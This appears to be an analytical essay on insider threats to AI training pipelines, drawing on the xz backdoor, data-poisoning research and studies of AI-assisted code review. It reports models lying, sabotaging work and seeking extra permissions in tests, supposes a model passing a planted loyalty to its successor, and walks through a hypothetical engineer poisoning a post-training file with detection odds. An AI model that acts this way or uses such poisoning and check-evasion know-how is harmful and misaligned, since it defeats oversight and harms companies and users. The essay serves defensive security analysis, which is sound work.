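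The xz pattern carries over almost unchanged to the open-source libraries that AI companies use in their training systems. Some of these libraries depend on a few maintainers, so an attacker could earn control of one and reach many companies without being hired by any of them. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* argues that AI could make such attacks common, which is worth taking seriously because agents can write useful patches in bulk. But using a library to change a model in a way that helps the attacker is harder than using it to steal data.

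### When most of the code comes from a model

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president gave a similar share for his company in April. Collin had to decide whether to trust one person, whereas a manager at these companies has to trust the engineer who gives the instructions, the model that writes the code, the model that reviews it, and everyone who helped train both models.

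AI-written code gives a human attacker a new excuse. Jia Tan had to pass off a stray dot as a typing error. An engineer can now say that the model wrote the faulty line and that they missed it in review, and colleagues will have seen that happen honestly. But asking the model for the flaw leaves a record, and typing it by hand may stand out more as hand-written code becomes rare.

The model could also be the insider. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies should treat AI models as potential insiders. In their account, an insider has authorised access and does harm with it, on purpose or not. Models on classified networks have that access, and in tests models have lied, sabotaged work and tried to gain extra permissions. Most official rules on insiders, though, refer only to people. Martin and Mercer define an insider as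 a person who betrays trust, and replace "person" with "entity" to include AI.

Both papers also give reasons for caution. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that bad behaviour in an adversarial test does not mean a model will behave that way at work. Martin and Mercer think several well-known examples of deceptive models can be explained without any intention to deceive. The agent that attacked a real project during AISI's tests shows that harm outside the laboratory is possible, but the agent was trying to finish its task and had no long-term plan.

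Calling a model a patient insider assumes more about its intentions than calling it an insider. A careless model with too many permissions can do damage at any time. Patient tampering would require a model to have a goal from the start, recognise when it was safe to act, and behave well until then across thousands of separate sessions. No public evidence shows a model doing this in deployment.

A model may not need patience, because it can inherit the trust placed in its predecessor. Jia Tan worked for 14 months to get commit access. When a company moves its engineers from one model to the next, the new model can take over the old one's permissions on its first day. It must first pass a period of testing, but this is much shorter than 14 months, and models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

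Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. A model with a planted loyalty could do the same for its principal, so the attacker would need to succeed only once. Replacing models quickly would no longer offer protection, since each new model would be another chance to pass the loyalty on. Anthropic says people still choose the goals and judge the results, so an attacker could not rely on this method yet. The share of training work that people check therefore matters more than the share of code that a model writes.

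### A data engineer's three years

An engineer could join an AI company on behalf of a foreign intelligence service that wants the company's coding model to leave out a security check whenever a project's files contain a certain phrase.

In the first year, the engineer passes the interviews under their real name and does good work. They could lose their motive during this time, because their employer pays well and company shares may soon be worth more than anything the service can offer. The service might also lose interest or find a faster method. Or the engineer could end up on a team that builds billing software, and repeatedly asking a manager for a transfer to training data would attract attention, a risk Jia Tan never faced.

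Early in the second year, the engineer becomes responsible for a file of 400,000 coding examples that the company uses in post-training. They add 300 poisoned examples, a number in the range that worked for simple triggers in experiments. Suppose a colleague checks 200 random examples before each training run and would recognise any poisoned one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 300/400,000)^200, or about 14%. If the company uses the file for six models and the colleague draws a new sample each time, the chance of discovery rises to about 59%. Training new models frequently therefore gives the attacker more opportunities, but it also makes discovery more likely if each run is inspected.

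Planting even a narrow loyalty could be far riskier. The lowest share of poison that Lamerton and Roger tested was 3.125%. At that share, the file would hold 12,500 poisoned examples, and a sample of 200 would contain about six. But the colleague might not recognise poison that looks like ordinary code, in which case both calculations overstate the attacker's risk.

Later that year the first model trained on the file reaches customers. The engineer can test the phrase before release, but a log of those tests might look strange afterwards. Other training may have diluted the backdoor too much. If so, the engineer has to add more examples, and each addition is recorded under their name.

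In the third year somebody replaces the file with better examples written by a newer model. This removes the poison from future training, though suspicion wasn't the reason for the change. Perhaps the new examples carry the backdoor because the poisoned model wrote them, as happened by accident with the goblins. More likely the trigger phrase never came up while the model was writing them, so the backdoor is gone and the engineer has to start again.

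If the backdoor survives, the service still has to get its trigger phrase into the files of a target that uses this company's model. A customer may notice the missing check and report it as a bug. Most such reports would not expose the backdoor, because coding models make similar mistakes by accident. But if someone at the company connects two of the reports and finds the 300 examples, the change history can be used to identify and locate the person who added them.

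The service would then have to ask whether the three years had been worth it. Another officer who obtained a colleague's password in the second year could have added the same 300 examples in an afternoon, under the colleague's name. The engineer's main advantage is being there to fix things when the file changes.

### What should happen if this is right

The predictions below concern cases that become public by the end of 2028, because predictions about secret attacks are only useful if someone could see that they were wrong. They are ordered roughly from most to least likely. Companies will hide some cases, and an attacker who is still waiting for better AI would not show up in the public ones, so a lack of cases would not be evidence for or against most of these predictions.

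| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Most documented tampering with models will involve stolen accounts, poisoning from outside, or staff who turned against their employer after joining | Most cases involve people who took the job in order to tamper |
| When an insider alters a commercial model's behaviour, the change will usually be in post-training data, graders, instructions or the deployed copy | Insiders mostly use pretraining data |
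| A planted change that lasts through several models will have survived in reused data, graders or code | The change persists after the company has replaced all of these |
| Users or customers may notice symptoms first, but people with internal access will find the cause | An outsider traces a planted change to its source through ordinary access to a closed model |
| An AI agent that harms a training pipeline will do so with permissions it received at the start, without a long period of building trust | Logs show an agent planning the harm, passing up chances for months, and acting after it gained more access |
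| As companies make passwords and model swaps harder to exploit, a larger share of known attempts will involve recruiting or placing staff | Companies tighten these controls and the share stays the same or falls |

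## Which controls would have stopped it, and how well they work

Several ordinary precautions would have stopped the xz backdoor as Jia Tan built it, and most don't require anyone to suspect Jia Tan. But an attacker with two years to prepare can plan around controls that are already in place, so the table also gives the attacker's likely response to each one.

| Control | Would it have stopped this backdoor? | How an attacker could respond |
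|---|---|---|
| Paid or shared maintenance | Possibly, since Collin would have needed Jia Tan less | Apply for the paid job |
| A second person approves every change | Probably not | Supply the second person |
| Releases built from the public repository | Yes | Put the altered build file in the repository |
| Fewer libraries inside sshd | Yes | Choose a library that sshd needs |
| Automatic timing of logins | Probably, if the test ran sshd the way a server does | Write faster code |
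| Reproducible builds alone | No | No response needed |

Lins and colleagues give two reasons to pay maintainers. Maintainers with enough time and money are less likely to hand security work to someone they can't fully trust, and they cost more to bribe. Pay would not have cured Collin's health problems, though, and he would still have had to find a second maintainer. They also suggest that companies that earn money from a project lend it developers when its maintainer is overloaded. That would have suited xz better, because a developer whose identity and employer were known could have taken over the chores that made Jia Tan useful.

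GitHub lets a project require a second person's approval for each change. In xz that person would have been Collin, who would have had to review two unreadable test files in a directory full of similar ones. His review would not have covered the altered build file, which was in the release tarball but not in the repository. A more useful control would have been for both maintainers to make each tarball and compare the results, as Collin once did for version 5.4.5.

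Lins and colleagues propose that hosting sites make the tarball automatically from instructions in the repository, or that distributions skip tarballs and build from the repository itself. They also suggest that projects store the commands that generate their test files instead of the finished files. The first two measures would have left out Jia Tan's altered build file, which was only in the tarball. All three would force an attacker to put malicious code where others can inspect it, but Freund thinks the attacker could have put everything in the public repository without anyone noticing.

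Removing liblzma from sshd would have stopped the backdoor no matter who wrote it or how well they hid it. A program that does need a risky library can run it in a separate process with few permissions. Android did this with its media decoders after a serious flaw in 2015, and web browsers do it too. According to Lins and colleagues, the main obstacle is that developers have to design each separation by hand.

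### Why two matching builds prove little

If Debian's build of xz 5.6.1 had been reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always gave an identical program, a volunteer who repeated the build from the same tarball would have got a matching program. The match would have shown that nobody had tampered with Debian's build machine, but both programs would have contained the backdoor because both builds ran the same altered build file.

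The volunteer could have found the backdoor by building once from the tarball and once from the repository, then comparing the two programs. Both builds would have had to be Debian or RPM packages, because the script did nothing in other builds and the programs might have matched again.

Lins and colleagues suggest combining reproducible builds with a transparency log, which is a public list of releases designed so that nobody can edit the list unnoticed. Each entry would give the release's fingerprint and the version of the repository it came from. If someone signed a release with a stolen key, the key's owner would see an unfamiliar entry. But Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases, so no entry would have looked unfamiliar, and only comparing the release with the repository would have helped.

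### Waiting and measuring

Some developers now wait before installing new releases so that others find the problems first. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among 12 people from six US government agencies, one of whom described delays of between a day and several weeks. A two-week delay would not have been enough for xz, because it would have let in version 5.6.0 on 9 March 2024, 20 days before Freund published his findings.

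Distributions could also look for problems themselves, for example by automatically repeating Freund's timing of sshd's help text after every library update, but someone would have to investigate the results. Freund suppressed the first warning because he had no time to pursue it, and the officials at the summit complained that security tools already produce far too many alerts. A distribution might do better to measure a few important programs carefully than to collect thousands of warnings that nobody reads.

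### The hypocrite commits

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel reviewers would notice planted flaws. They did not tell the kernel developers about the test. They used "hypocrite commits", patches that look like small improvements but introduce a security problem. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a report that they sent five patches from two sock-puppet accounts. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later found that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

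The five patches are weak evidence that reviewers can spot sabotage. Even if all five had been flawed and reviewers had rejected each one because of its flaw, reviewers could still miss up to 45% of such patches, at 95% confidence. Maintainers also reject patches for being unnecessary or badly written, so a rejection doesn't show that anyone saw the flaw. The patches also came from unknown accounts, as Jia Tan's did in 2021, but by 2024 Jia Tan could make changes without anyone's approval.

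The experiment caused an outcry when it became widely known in April 2021. A group of security professionals and academics objected in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* that the researchers had used the developers as human subjects. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April, writing that they had not obtained appropriate consent and approval, and that they should have worked with the kernel community beforehand.

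The kernel developers still had to decide whether they could trust the university's other work. They began removing its earlier patches, then stopped removing most of them after the board said the recent ones appeared to have been sent in good faith. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the board had to review 435 commits again. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added an account the board had missed, a Gmail address from which a visiting student had sent four patches. A handful of deliberately bad patches thus made a great deal of work for volunteers and cast suspicion on many honest ones.

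### When output doubles

Reviewers now also have much more code to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of changes that a developer asks colleagues to accept) each engineer merged.

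The company reached that point after ten months. The 564 developers active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that colleagues merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to roughly 99. An insider would have had about nine times as many changes without human review to hide among.

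The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled.

The flat revert rate shows that colleagues did not start undoing a larger share of the changes. The changes could still have become worse, because the rate depends on both how many changes are faulty and how many of those faults people notice and undo. The revert rate is 2% if 4% of changes are faulty and people undo half of them, but also if 8% are faulty and people undo a quarter. He and colleagues acknowledge that these rates miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and they claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

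A successful backdoor would not show up in either rate. On the day before Freund's disclosure, all of Jia Tan's malicious commits would have counted as merged and none as reverted.

The company was unusually keen on AI and let staff spend without limit on it, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. Still, open-source projects run by AI developers show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 at 224 organisations. By the end, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the others.

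Reviewers had not necessarily become careless. The same number of comments spread over 2.83 times as much code would have lowered the rate to about 35%. People also still reviewed around 80% of the changes without detected AI use. They reviewed a far smaller share of the changes from 42 accounts that submitted in bulk, less than 30% in some quarters.

Other studies conflict on how closely people check AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from humans but were merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny. A change can draw many comments because reviewers read it carefully or because it is confusing, so comment counts alone can't show how closely people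 checked it.

These studies measured reviewers' attention and did not plant anything for them to find. Anthropic's estimate for its AI reviewer concerned bugs that were presumably accidental, and Lamerton and Roger tested their monitor on poison that was common and openly violent. Neither result shows how often an AI reviewer would catch a subtle change by someone who had practised against it.

Malicious intent is harder to detect than a coding fault. Officials at the summit thought the best way to disguise a malicious commit was to copy a textbook example of a common programming mistake, because the author could then claim it was an accident. They were more confident about recognising deliberately scrambled code. Checking for such code might have helped with xz, although ordinary build files are so cryptic that the extra lines blended in.

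### Judging the contributor

Reviewers who can't tell whether a change is malicious might look for signs in the person who sent it. In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) propose tracking contributors' influence on a project, working hours, tone and relationships, then testing the code more closely where several of these change together. When they tried this on xz's records, they found that Jia Tan changed about 132 lines per file on average, compared with 47 for Collin, and had more influence on the code around the time of the malicious changes. When a program sorted Jia Tan's messages by writing style, two groups fitted best, which the researchers took as a possible sign of two authors.

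All of these signs have innocent explanations. Jia Tan's many translation updates probably inflate the line counts. One person may write differently when announcing a release than when arguing about a bug. Welsh and colleagues note that Jia Tan also submitted harmless code at unusual hours. They knew who the attacker was before they started and did not measure how many honest contributors the method would flag.

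Even a good detector would mostly flag honest people, because attackers are rare. Suppose 5 of 100,000 maintainers are attackers, and a detector flags 80% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4 attackers and about 1,000 honest maintainers, so only about one in 250 flagged people would be an attacker. That might be acceptable if a flag led to another review of the code, but a flag would be a poor reason to remove someone from a project.

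Attackers can also fake some of these records. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 critical projects on GitHub and found that attackers could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of them. They could also claim 573,043 email addresses and take credit for other people's past work. Signing commits would make this harder, but 95.4% of users had never signed one. Signatures would not have exposed Jia Tan, who did the work and signed the releases under the same name.

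Checking contributors' legal identities is more intrusive. Lins and colleagues suggest requiring proof of identity only when a project promotes someone to maintainer, so newcomers could still send patches under any name. Debian maintainers already check each other's identity documents in person before the project accepts a new member's signing key. But a state can supply false papers or bribe someone with real ones. Lins and colleagues also warn that maintainers of privacy software could face repression if their names became public.

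Some officials at the summit favoured verifying every maintainer and banning software if authorities found inappropriate foreign influence. Others argued that people in open source build reputations without revealing who they are, and that users can judge a project by how it develops its software. Bans based on nationality would be a particularly bad response to xz because nobody has established which country Jia Tan came from. They would mostly exclude honest volunteers, and an attacker could claim to live somewhere else.

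Projects could instead limit what any one maintainer can do. The anonymity network Tor relies on a small group of people, known personally to its community, to run the servers that decide which machines belong to the network. A majority of those servers must agree, so corrupting one person is not enough to control the decision. Few projects have enough trusted people to do this, and xz had only Collin.

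### What AI companies can do

Companies that train AI models know who their staff are and can restrict what each person changes. In 2024 the research institute RAND described five security levels for protecting model weights, from level 1, for amateur attackers, to level 5, for top-priority operations by the most capable states. Insiders appear at level 3. The levels mainly address theft, so they don't measure how well a company would stop an employee from altering a model.

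Two-person approval would stop any employee from changing training data, a grader or a stored model without a second employee's consent. But the second employee has to understand what they are approving, which is harder when a model wrote most of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A second approval adds little protection if both people rely on the same model's summary.

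One proposed control is the comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company stops releasing anything that depends on that work until they can. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

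These audits would catch careless approval better than sabotage, because a malicious engineer may understand the change and lie about its purpose. They would still make it harder for a colleague to approve the change without reading it. No company has tried them yet, so nobody knows how much they would slow research or how well auditors would agree with one another.

Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Both companies' model development is also certified under ISO 42001, an AI management standard. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the standard covers whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who placed the company at a stage where automatic reviews check the work and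 people step in only for exceptions. A patient insider would try hard to make changes that the automatic reviews don't flag. These statements don't establish whether one engineer could change a training file alone.

Provenance records would help most after someone has found a problem. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes SLSA, a standard for recording which system built a piece of software, with what instructions and from which components. An AI company could keep similar records of who added each training example, which program or model produced it, and which models later trained on it. If a colleague found one poisoned example, the company could look for others from the same source and identify every affected model. The kernel's advisory board could find most of the Minnesota patches because Git had kept such a history, though a private email address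 hid four of them.

The records cannot show that an example is safe. One official at the summit compared secure development to a clean kitchen, in which a cook can still make dangerous food. Companies may also resist the effort of keeping the records. A 2025 US government order required suppliers to provide machine-readable records of this kind, but a later order withdrew the requirement because the government had not thought it through. Companies that train models have more reason to keep such records for themselves, since retraining a model after a mistake can be very expensive.

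Staff screening can reveal a false identity or an undisclosed tie to a competitor. It is much less useful against someone with a genuine background who intends to wait. Lins and colleagues also doubt that employment law deters attackers much, because a careful attacker can always claim an innocent mistake. Companies could screen people again before giving them control of training data or graders, and limit how many people have that control. They would need to apply these measures by role, because extra checks on foreign staff would alienate honest employees and miss domestic insiders.

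Tampering exercises would test all of these measures together. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the monitoring catches it. The same exercise could use an employee who plants a harmless change in a training file. Unlike the Minnesota researchers, a company can get consent by telling staff that such tests happen but not when. It also needs to keep a private list of the planted changes so that it can remove them before they reach a real model.

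A small exercise with planted changes can easily give too much confidence in reviewers. If they caught all 20 planted changes, they might still miss as many as 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Changes unlike those 20 might be much harder to catch. The person planting the changes should know the reviewers' habits and get several attempts, as a real insider would.

### How checks combine

Suppose a company has three checks and each misses half of all bad changes. If the misses are independent, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of bad changes get past all three. But if an insider hides changes in a way that defeats every check, the same half may get past all three, making them no more effective than one.

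Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of bad changes are hidden well enough to defeat every check, and each check independently misses a third of the rest. Each check still misses half of all bad changes, and the three together miss 0.25 + 0.75 × (1/3)³, or about 28%. Adding more checks of the same kind could never bring that below 25%.

At an AI company, the models that write a change, review it and monitor the training data may all be versions of the same model. They could easily share a blind spot, and an employee with access to all three could search for it. Using another company's model for one of the checks might help, and so might having a person read a random sample of the data without seeing the models' verdicts.

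Many of the checks on xz failed together because they depended on Jia Tan, who made the tarball, explained the test files and received the bug reports. Three other controls would not have depended on anything Jia Tan said: comparing the tarball with the repository, keeping liblzma out of sshd, and timing logins. To get past all three, the attacker would have had to commit the altered build file to the public repository, find another route into sshd and make the backdoor run faster.
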